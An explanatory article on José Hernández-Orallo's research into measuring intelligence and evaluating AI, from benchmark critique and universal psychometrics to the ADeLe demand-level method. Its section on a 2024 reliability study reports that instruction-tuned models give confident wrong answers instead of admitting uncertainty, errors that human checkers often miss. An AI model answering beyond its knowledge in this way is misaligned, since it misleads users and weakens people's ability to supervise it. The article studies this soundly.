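# José Hernández-Orallo on Measuring Intelligence and Evaluating AI

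## Who is José Hernández-Orallo, and why does he distrust benchmark scores?

José Hernández-Orallo is a computer scientist who studies how to measure what people, animals and machines can do. He holds a doctorate in logic and philosophy of science, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor José Hernández-Orallo*, and joined the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV) in 1996. He is now Director of Research at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, on partial leave from his chair in Valencia. He wrote *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), a book on testing minds of every kind, and sits on the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office. In November 2026, VRAIN (2026), the UPV's institute for AI research, announced that he had won that year's Aritmel prize, Spain's national award for computing.

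AI developers report much of their progress through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions or problems, and a system's score is usually the share it answers correctly. Hernández-Orallo objects that people treat this score as a measure of the system's ability, when it is a measure of performance. Performance depends on both the system and the test items, so it changes when the mix of items changes. Ability is the level of difficulty a system can handle, which is a property of the system itself. The distinction comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits through tests.

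Hernández-Orallo uses addition as an example in an interview, Hernández-Orallo and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*. Nobody can add numbers of unlimited length, so saying that someone "can add" means little unless we know how many digits they can manage. A person who reliably adds five-digit numbers in ten seconds has an ability of five digits on that scale. Knowing this, we can predict that they will succeed with three digits and fail with thirty, even on sums they haven't seen before.

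An average score does not allow such a prediction. Let w(d) be the share of a benchmark's items at difficulty d, and p(d) the system's success rate on those items. The average score is the sum of w(d) × p(d) over all difficulties, so it depends on the designer's choice of w(d) as well as on the system. For example, an adder that never fails up to five digits and always fails beyond that scores 100% on a test of three-digit sums, 50% if half the sums have ten digits instead, and zero if all of them do.

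Real benchmarks have the same problem. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced his team's ADeLe method, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that averaged 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. That average doesn't help estimate the model's chance of solving a very easy problem or a very hard one from the same contest. It is also a poor predictor of the model's results on other mathematics benchmarks.

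### How the argument developed

Hernández-Orallo was making this case before large language models existed. His survey *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) divided the field's tests into two approaches. Task-oriented evaluation checks how well a system does a particular job. It includes problem benchmarks, human discrimination (people judge the system, as in the Turing test) and peer confrontation (systems compete with one another, as chess programs do). Ability-oriented evaluation describes a system by its cognitive abilities. He considered this approach harder, and few researchers used it. The candidates he reviewed included tests adapted from human and animal psychology and tests derived from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

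The task-oriented approach works well enough for a chess program, because everyone knows what the program is for, but less well for a system that people use for thousands of jobs that no test designer listed.

By 2023 such systems were in wide use, and he and fifteen co-authors published the complaint in *Science*. Their paper, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023), focuses on what an average hides. In one case, a system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If the same system were tested only on light-skinned faces, its accuracy would rise sharply. In another case, an AI system beat six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening, yet missed several cancers that all six had caught.

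Averaging also weights tasks in ways that nobody has defended. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, ranked systems by a simple mean, so a task about understanding sports counted for as much as one about causal reasoning. Burnell applied the point to law in VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, arguing that a 90th-percentile score on the bar exam is not enough to decide whether to trust a model with legal work, because the questions it failed may be the ones that matter or come up often.

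Outsiders could check all this if researchers published their results item by item, but they rarely did. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. Burnell and colleagues propose that researchers break scores down by features that affect success, build benchmarks around specific abilities, and release every result along with the details of every item.

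Publishing the breakdown does not help when the test items are faulty, and Zhou and colleagues describe three common faults. The first is contamination, in which test items leak into a model's training text. The model then reproduces answers it has memorised, and its score overstates its ability.

The second fault, which they call amalgamation, is bundling many easy steps into one item. If an exercise contains ten simple additions and gives credit only when all ten are right, it is much harder than a single addition but requires no more skill with numbers. A system that gets each sum right 95% of the time, with independent slips, will complete the set only about 60% of the time. Some tests of the most advanced AI models still use all-or-nothing marking. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, reported a top score of 33.2% on GDP.pdf, a test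 of professional document reading whose headline figure credits a task only if the answer meets every criterion. Some of the missing 67% may be inability and some may be accumulated slips, but the headline figure can't separate the two.

Multiple choice causes the third problem, funnelling. Fewer options make an item easier to guess without changing the thinking it requires. A system that can solve half the items and picks at random from four options on the rest will score 62.5% on average.

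Contamination raises scores, amalgamation lowers them, and funnelling can do either. A low score can therefore mislead as badly as a high one, so this is not simply a sceptic's argument that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities.

Hernández-Orallo has helped build benchmarks that he criticises. He co-authored BIG-bench, whose paper has "capabilities" in its title, but he says on his website that he and his co-authors measured "only performance". He also co-authored Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions published in *Nature*, and on the same website he recommends a commentary on its limitations.

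### The 2024 study of reliability

Hernández-Orallo's best-known evidence that rising average scores can hide problems is now dated, since its newest models are from 2023. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked whether people could more easily anticipate models' mistakes as the models improved. They tested 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series (from the small GPT-3 models of 2020 up to GPT-4), ten from Meta's LLaMA series, and twelve from the open BLOOM project. Some were raw models, while developers had "shaped up" the others by training them further to follow instructions, often using human feedback.

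The team used five benchmarks:

- additions of numbers with 1 to 100 digits;
- anagrams of 3 to 20 letters;
- questions about the largest city within a given distance of another city;
- multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level;
- 730 practical text jobs, such as putting a patient's list of drugs in alphabetical order.

The models received every item in 15 natural phrasings and produced about 4.2 million answers. Software classified each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. The avoidant category covered refusals, hedges and output that didn't answer the question.

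In one of the study's two surveys, participants recruited online said how hard they found the items. The team used their replies to place every item on a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to get it wrong. Adding 24427 and 7120, for example, had a difficulty of about 35. In the other survey, participants judged whether models' answers were right.

Larger and more shaped-up models answered more items correctly, and harder items produced more errors, as a user would expect. But the gains came mostly on the harder items, and the models remained unreliable on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions.

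Avoidance nearly vanished in GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced much of it. To track this, Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues calculated wrong answers as a share of all wrong and avoidant answers. They call a high share "ultracrepidarian", an old word for giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. The share was much higher in shaped-up models than in raw ones, and among raw models it grew with size. Models also didn't avoid harder items more often, even though avoidance would have been most useful there.

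Human checking did not make up for this. Participants reliably caught wrong answers only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, participants typically mistook 10% to 40% of wrong answers for right ones. "Humans are not able to supervise these models," Hernández-Orallo concluded. His conclusion goes further than the evidence, since most participants were not experts in anything they were checking.

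The paper's title also needs a qualification. The newer models were better by the usual standard, since they were right more often and less affected by changes of wording. Much of the avoidance in the raw models was stray text that did not address the question, rather than caution. But a user can see that stray text is useless, while a fluent wrong answer is much harder to spot, so the decline is in how easily people can tell when to rely on a model.

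Zhou and colleagues suspected that developers had caused this by pursuing higher benchmark scores, which rise with a right answer on any item, easy or hard, and by training models not to hedge. They did not think that scale made it inevitable. They also acknowledged that they had left out models that use tools or reason at length. Their later addendum shows similar failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, but it collects dozens of anecdotes and gives no rates.

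A newer test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience, measures guessing directly. It penalises wrong answers and lets a model decline to answer. Among the questions a model did not get right, its "hallucination rate" is the share on which it guessed instead of declining. This is nearly the same ratio that the 2024 study used. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for accuracy on this test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The most accurate model does not always rank first overall. In Artificial Analysis' results for September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, but GPT-6 Astra had the top overall score, by 44 to 43. GPT-6 Astra gave fewer right answers, so it must also have given fewer wrong ones and declined more often.

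A low hallucination rate can be misleading, because a model that declined every question would score zero. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' results, at 1%.

AA-Omniscience does not show whether models still fail on things people find easy. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests sensitivity to wording by comparing ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires consistent success across reworded versions of an instruction. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88% under the stricter measure, and the score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83.1% to 40%. Variation between runs can be just as damaging. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several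 were flawless in the runs they finished but failed outright on another, so a single successful run would have ranked them among the best.

### What benchmarks are good for

Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors acknowledge the benefits of benchmarks and average scores. Burnell and colleagues call the use of averages understandable because they summarize performance at a glance and make systems easy to compare, and Zhou and colleagues grant that benchmarking has guided progress in AI. A fixed set of items with an answer key is easy to run on each new model. It also gives rival developers a common target that none of them can redefine later.

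Some decisions need little more than an overall score. On Artificial Analysis' composite index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. For a company choosing between the two for general office work, that comparison is more useful than a table of several thousand item results. Artificial Analysis also publishes separate results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra leads on building 3D scenes but trails Claude Fable 5.2 on physics reasoning.

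Reporting results in finer detail requires someone to annotate the items, which is slow, and results split into small groups can show patterns that are only noise. Burnell and colleagues recommend using larger and more varied sets of items and deciding in advance which features to examine. They would accept averages if breakdowns were published alongside them.

The hardest objection is that measuring an ability, unlike counting right answers, requires a theory of what makes an item hard. The number of digits works well enough for addition, but making a cup of coffee is easy for a person and hard for a machine, and with complex integrals it is often the reverse. Hernández-Orallo accepts that difficulty is "subjective to a point". But he replies, in the interview with Steffen, that the pattern is more regular within a single task such as addition, where language models and people both fail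 more often as the sums get longer.

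## Can one theory of testing cover humans, animals and machines?

In *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) looks for a scale of difficulty that does not depend on who takes the test. Tests for humans lack such a scale. An IQ score compares a person with a population whose average the designers set at 100, and psychometricians usually work out how hard an item is from the results of people who have tried it.

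Machines have no such population, because AI systems don't form a species and a developer can make thousands of near-copies of one program. The "average machine" therefore depends on which machines someone decides to count. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) raise this objection to the idea of a machine IQ in *Measuring universal intelligence*. David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia, was Hernández-Orallo's main collaborator on this work. Animal researchers have a related problem, since they usually devise separate tests for separate species.

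Tests designed for humans were also easy to game. In 2003 Dowe and P. Sanghi wrote a fairly simple program that scored about as well as people on IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) explain in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the program worked because most questions came in a few formats, such as filling in a missing letter or number.

Hernández-Orallo calls his alternative universal psychometrics. He wants to measure the abilities of humans, other animals, computers, hybrids and groups within one theory, which requires deriving a task's difficulty from the task itself.

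### Difficulty as the cost of a solution

The theory starts from algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of sixteen alternating ones and zeros is simple, because a program can print "10" eight times. Sixteen random digits have no pattern to exploit, so the program has to include every digit.

This measure ignores running time. A tiny program that needs a century to finish counts as simple. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant, written Kt, that charges for time as well:

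Kt(x) = the smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time in steps), over all programs that output x.

Suppose two programs produce the same string. One is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 (2^10) steps, so its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its steps is 20 + 10 = 30. The other is only 12 bits long but takes 1,048,576 (2^20) steps, so it has a higher total, 12 + 20 = 32, despite being shorter. If no other program has a total below 30, the string's Kt is 30.

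It makes sense to add a program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time because each extra bit doubles the number of programs to search through, and each extra unit of the logarithm doubles the time needed to run one. Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the total work of finding a solution by trial and error.

Hernández-Orallo used Kt to grade the letter series in his C-tests, which he presented in *Beyond the Turing Test* in 2000. The series "a, d, g, j" has a Kt of 9, and the next letter is m. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a Kt of 12. It interleaves two patterns, one running backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one skipping every other letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g. Any series can continue in many ways, so he kept only those whose shortest explanation had no alternative of similar complexity.

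People did worse as Kt rose, even though Hernández-Orallo had calculated it without any human data. Their scores also correlated with their results on a conventional IQ test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call this correlation "high" but give no coefficient. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) describes the results as preliminary.

Agreement with IQ was encouraging for a test of people, but it meant that the C-test shared a weakness of IQ tests, since a program specialised for letter series could also do well on it. Bayesian Investor's blog review of the book, *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), praises the C-test for its objective answers and near absence of cultural bias, but expresses disappointment that a 960-line program matches humans on this kind of test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that the C-test measured at most one part of intelligence, the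 ability to infer a rule from examples.

### From letter series to an "anytime" test

Letter series are passive, because nothing the test-taker does changes what comes next. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) offered a definition for agents that act. In their setting an agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and chooses actions. For example, a chimpanzee might see a ball in one of three cells and get a banana for pressing the matching button. Their formula is:

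Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, with a maximum of 1. The sum runs over every computable environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agreed with the general idea but argued that nobody could use the formula as a test, because it requires infinitely many environments, each lasting forever, and a measure of complexity that no procedure can compute. They estimated that the sixteen or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. Many of those would be useless because they would give the same reward whatever the agent did.

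In their 2010 replacement, they measured complexity with a version of Kt that counts the longest time an environment takes to respond. They admitted only environments in which the agent never loses the ability to affect its rewards. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and a random agent's expected average reward must be zero, so fast but aimless activity earns nothing on average.

The test also adapts to whoever is taking it. It starts at complexity 1 with a time limit of about a microsecond, and the limit grows by half with each new environment. Complexity rises or falls by a proportion equal to half the average reward, so an agent that averages 0.4 at complexity 10 moves up to 12, while one that averages −0.4 drops to 8. The time limit exceeds one second after about 35 environments, so a human who had no chance to act in the early rounds can begin to respond. The final score is the average reward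 over all the environments. The test is called "anytime" because an examiner can stop it at any point and still have an estimate.

### The 2011 experiment

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to twenty doctoral students and staff from a university department, and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward each action brings in each situation. This version was not adaptive and ignored speed.

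Each test had seven exercises on boards of three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the board in the same repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. Players had to work out which was which, and the symbols on the human interface gave no hint. Over 350 moves, a successful player would learn to follow Good and avoid Evil.

People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference easily explained by chance. Both scored lower when the characters' pattern was more complex. This was a modest success for the theory, because one calculated measure of complexity predicted difficulty for two very different kinds of learner.

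The similar averages meant that the test had failed, though. The team did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so a test that scored it level with university researchers was missing most of what separates them. The study also had weaknesses, since it was small and the team had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted that longer or harder exercises would help people, who already found some of the patterns very difficult. They blamed the choice of environments, because randomly generated boards leave little room for social skill or for building on earlier knowledge.

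This verdict is somewhat circular. The test was supposed to replace human judgements of intelligence with a calculation, but the team rejected its result because it clashed with their own judgement. Any new measure has to match some clear cases, as early thermometers had to read higher in boiling water than in ice. Still, if researchers keep changing the environments until people score higher, they are calibrating the test on humans after all.

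As a remedy, the team proposed a "Darwin-Wallace distribution", which favours environments containing other agents shaped by evolution. The anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page lists it among the project's results. The 2011 paper also suggested the name "universal psychometrics". The wider programme could continue even if one test failed, because *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) defines it as covering the evaluation of any kind of subject "with or without universal tests".

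### Separating ability from generality

Hernández-Orallo later found a second problem in moving from letter series to environments. In a C-test, the program that generates the series is also the solution, so the designer can measure the complexity of either. In an interactive task, the environment and its solution can differ in complexity. A very complicated environment may have a trivial solution, such as staying still, while the board game Go has short rules but is hard to play well. In his 2014 note, he therefore bases difficulty on the complexity of the solution.

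*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) refines this into the logarithm of the computational steps needed to find an acceptable solution, including those spent trying and checking candidates. Its running example is a task in which a dolphin called Talon had to choose whichever of two boards had fewer dots. Researchers have run similar tasks with sea lions, bears, pigeons and salamanders. In principle, the definition gives the task the same difficulty for all of them, though the examiner must set an acceptable error rate.

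Once each task has a difficulty, an examiner can plot an agent's success rate against difficulty. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines two measures from this curve. Ability is the area under the curve, which depends less on the mix of items than an average score does. Generality is how closely the curve resembles a step, with success on everything up to some difficulty and failure beyond it.

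The earlier adder is perfect up to five digits and never right beyond that. Suppose a second adder gets half of all sums right up to ten digits and none after that. The area is 5 for both, so they have equal ability. Their generality depends on this area, A, and on M, the area under the curve of difficulty multiplied by success rate. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors define spread as √(2M − A²), and generality as 1 divided by spread. For the first adder M is 12.5, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. For the second M is 25, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2.

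An agent that fails half the easy sums may be missing a whole type of sum, such as those that involve carrying. The measure reflects this gap without anyone listing the types in advance. But it cannot distinguish such a specialist from an agent that knows every type and makes random mistakes, because both produce the same curve.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to C-test results from 48 people and 12 programs. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high ability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series of the kind they were built for and failed easy ones of other kinds. This result is a good answer to the problem raised by the 2003 program, which had matched people only on total score.

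The new measure does not fix the problem with the 2011 experiment. When the team reanalysed those results, people and Q-learning still had similar ability, and Q-learning was the more general of the two. The measure can identify a specialist only if the test is varied enough for the specialist to fail parts of it.

### Is there a universal g factor?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained the pattern with a single common factor, g. In the book, Hernández-Orallo asks whether g could be a component of all abilities in any kind of mind.

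The 2021 paper makes the question more precise by distinguishing g, which describes a population, from generality, which describes an individual. The two don't always go together. When 496 people solved a set of mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation in their results, yet some of them were very general.

If two agents are both perfectly general, the more able one solves everything the other solves. In a population of such agents, success on one task would correlate with success on others, producing a strong g. A universal g is therefore possible in theory, but it isn't guaranteed, because developers can build specialists. A sample with enough of them would show a weak g or none.

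The paper offers a reason to expect agents to be general. If tasks are equally likely and resources are limited, an agent gains most by covering all the easy tasks before attempting any hard ones. Evolution or training could therefore favour general agents, though real environments often reward some tasks far more than others.

Spearman also proposed that g weakens among more able people. According to Bayesian Investor, Hernández-Orallo conjectures in the book that the opposite holds for minds in general. The 2021 data partly support his conjecture but do not settle it. The correlation between ability and generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for people on the letter series, but it was negative for a set of flower-classifying programs. These figures also concern individual generality rather than g, so they do not test his conjecture directly.

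### Objections to the theory

Critics can fairly object that algorithmic complexity is uncomputable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that Kt is computable, and that designers can do the slow calculations before anyone takes the test. Others have built tests on approximations, including *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and, in 2026, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues' *SuperARC*, which is aimed at the latest AI models. The reply works for letter series and small boards, but less well for ordinary tasks such as reviewing a contract, whose Kt nobody can calculate. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe said that finding the shortest description of noughts and crosses, which takes about 40 rules to describe in one standard language, was already a challenging problem.

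Complexity also depends on the reference machine, the programming language used to measure length. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" would be easier in a language with a built-in command for reversing the alphabet. The standard reply is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so the lengths measured in two languages can differ only by a constant. That constant hardly matters for long objects, but it can matter for test items because they are short.

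The size of the distortion depends on how the formula uses complexity. Suppose two languages assign one environment complexities that differ by ten bits. In Legg and Hutter's sum, the environment's weight changes by a factor of 1,024, which is why Hernández-Orallo argues that a suitable choice of machine could produce virtually any measure of performance. On a difficulty scale, the same difference moves the item by ten units, which is a smaller distortion but could still reorder a test whose items have difficulties of 9, 12 and 14.

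The weighting of tasks can also be called arbitrary. Hernández-Orallo objects that Legg and Hutter's formula favours easy environments, when most examiners would give hard ones at least equal importance. The area under the curve treats every unit of difficulty equally, so an agent that succeeds up to level 20 scores twice as much as one that stops at 10. This weighting is easier to defend, but it is still a choice. He grants that two agents can have the same area under their curves when one is better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones, and that which matters more depends on the examiner's purpose.

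The most practical problem is that, without a usable Kt, researchers have to choose another measure of difficulty, and their choice can change the result. The 2021 paper compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. When the team rated flowers as harder if similar flowers belonged to other species, a neural network had the highest ability. When they instead used the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify each flower, a linear discriminant, which is much simpler than a neural network, came first.

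### The book's reception and rival definitions

*The Measure of All Minds* won the 2018 PROSE Award for computing and information sciences, and the Financial Times called it a step towards "a less human-centred understanding of intelligence". Bayesian Investor compares the best chapters to classic works on causality and probability, but finds the book sometimes poorly focused and thinks it achieves less of its ambitions than those works did. The reviewer also says Hernández-Orallo prefers rigorous analysis even when this means leaving the most important problems alone.

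Others have kept humans as the reference point. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. On this definition, a system that needs a million examples to learn a game is less intelligent than one that reaches the same level after ten. Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, as Hernández-Orallo does, and thanks him for comments on the draft. Chollet's test, a set of visual puzzles called ARC, assumes only basic knowledge of the kind people are born with or acquire very early. This makes comparisons with people fairer but makes the test less universal.

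*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, relies even more on human psychology. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its abilities. Its score covers ten areas, such as memory and reasoning, taken from a leading theory of human cognition, and each area counts for 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

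Hernández-Orallo's 2021 paper argues that an objective definition of AGI requires a measure of generality that does not rely on any population, whereas the ten areas used by Hendrycks and colleagues come from studies of how people's abilities vary. The paper also treats generality as separate from ability, so an assistant that could do every simple task and nothing harder would be fully general without being very intelligent. The single percentage that Hendrycks and colleagues report combines the two. But they are asking how close AI is to an educated adult, and a list drawn from human abilities is a reasonable place to start for that question.

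## How does ADeLe measure what an AI system can do?

Nobody can calculate Kt for most ordinary tasks, so Hernández-Orallo and his collaborators now rate the difficulty of such tasks with written scoring guides, or rubrics. They call the method ADeLe, short for "Annotated Demand Levels". A language model rates how much of each ability and kind of knowledge a test item requires. The team then works out a system's abilities from how its success rate falls as those ratings rise. Zhou and colleagues released the first version in March 2025, and *Nature* published the final paper on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

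### Rating what an item demands

ADeLe has 18 scales:

| Type | What the scales cover |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
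| Other (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared online or in books and tests); volume (how long a competent person would need to read and complete it) |

Atypicality and volume help separate real difficulty from contamination and amalgamation. Another measure, unguessability, deals with funnelling. It is the percentage chance of getting an item wrong by guessing, so a question with four options scores 75. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, software calculates it from the number of options, without a rubric.

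Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high) and gives three example items per level. One item can have very different levels on different scales. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the test could be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

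The team wanted a given level to mean the same on every scale, so it based the levels on how rare success would be among people. For an item at level *l*, a random group of 10^*l* people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who gets it right. At level 3, the group is 1,000 people, which implies that about 3 in 1,000 would succeed, and each further level makes success ten times rarer.

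But the team set these levels without testing the public. It used education statistics as a guide for the knowledge scales and extended the result to the other scales as a rule of thumb. The Sally-Anne example suggests that the levels can be a poor match for how many people pass an item. By the team's definition, only about 3 people in 10,000 should pass a level-4 item, yet most children pass this test by about age five. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which uses similar demand levels, makes a more cautious assumption. It treats level 4 as a high demand on any ability, but does not assume that level 4 on working memory equals level 4 on understanding other minds.

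The items came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law school admission questions, olympiad mathematics and medical calculations. The team removed items that looked ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, which left 16,108. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated each item on one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before choosing a level, and produced 289,944 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so rating everything by hand would have taken roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

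Five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings of 50 items per scale, with three of them rating each item. They discussed large disagreements until they reached a consensus and settled small ones by majority vote. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 usually counts as good, GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86 and was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75. Before their discussion, the human raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.83. GPT-4o can evidently apply the rubrics as their authors intended, but people outside the team might read them differently. Zhou and colleagues accept that the levels have no "ground truth" and treat successful prediction as a further test of them.

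### Reading off an ability

If a model fails an item that needs a little reasoning and a lot of medical knowledge, we learn little about its reasoning. So the team measures each ability using only the items on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. For example, one medical question is rated level 2 for identifying relevant information and level 5 for applied sciences, so the team leaves it out when measuring how well a model identifies relevant information.

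The next step is to plot the model's success rate at each demand level and fit a falling S-shaped curve, which psychometricians call a characteristic curve. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with an ability of 4 gets about half of the level-4 items right.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It averages 62% on the roughly 3,800 items where no other demand is higher than the one for natural science. If someone repeated the 699 hardest items (level 5) 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, because nearly the whole test would be hard. But the success rate at each level would be the same, so the curve would not move and the ability would still be 4.3.

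Comparing abilities with demands can predict a failure and explain it. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, that attempts an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because its second ability is at level 2 and the item requires level 4. Improving its other three abilities would not help, since they already exceed the item's demands.

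These abilities depend on the choice of items more than the Llama example suggests. Repeating items leaves a curve unchanged, but adding different ones can shift it. A level-5 science item may also require level-5 logic, so using science items that require less logic could give the same model a different science ability score. In their supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how demands correlate across the full set of items.

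The ability estimates for very strong and very weak models also need careful interpretation. The team assumes that every model would score zero at level 20, and gives this assumed point half the total weight when fitting the curve. If a model still gets most level-5 items right, its estimated ability depends heavily on that assumption. In practice, the team calculates ability as the area under the curve, as in the 2021 work on generality. This area matches the 50% point only when the curve starts near 100%. The curves of some weak, older models start well below that, even with no demands, because the models often fail to follow the instruction.

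### What the benchmarks and models showed

Many of the 20 benchmarks did not measure what their designers claimed. Some required abilities they were not meant to test. The Civil Service Examination items, for example, come from a logical reasoning benchmark but also place considerable demands on several other scales. The reasoning section of LiveBench had the same problem. Other benchmarks covered too narrow a range of difficulty. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA all test reasoning about time, but their items have such similar demand levels that the results show little about how far a model's ability extends.

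The team tested 15 language models: six from OpenAI, ranging from the early Babbage-002 to the reasoning model o1; five Llama models from Meta; and four smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 by training them on R1's output. Small and distilled models had less knowledge than larger ones. Size had diminishing returns, though. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest on nearly every scale.

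Models trained to reason step by step did better than ordinary models at logical and quantitative reasoning, learning and abstraction, and identifying relevant information. They were also better at modelling other minds, which surprised the team, but that evidence comes from only about 300 items. The ordinary models were also instructed to reason step by step, so the advantage probably comes from the training rather than from writing out the steps. But this was not a controlled experiment, and the models differed in other ways.

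The *Nature* version also applies the scales to the dispute over whether language models can reason, using 20 more benchmarks presented as tests of reasoning. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on tests with low demands and below 15% on harder ones. Studies that seem to contradict each other may therefore have used tests of different difficulty. This is a good reason to ask how much reasoning a model can handle instead of whether it can reason. People who use "reasoning" to mean a particular kind of thinking will not be satisfied, because a success rate does not show how a model reached its answers.

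### Predicting success on new items

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether a given AI system will succeed on a given item, without running the system on it. Zhou and colleagues trained one for each of the 15 models. Each assessor is a random forest, a standard type of model that combines many decision trees, and its only inputs are the item's 18 demand levels and unguessability. The team compared these assessors with two others that use the text of the question instead. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The other is a small Llama model that the team fine-tuned to predict success.

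The comparison uses two measures. AUROC is the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. If a model succeeds on 60% of the items to which the assessor gave a 70% chance, the gap for that group is 0.10. Good calibration is not enough on its own, because an assessor that always predicted the model's average score would be well calibrated on familiar material but could not tell an easy item from a hard one.

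The table shows AUROC, with calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Assessor | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

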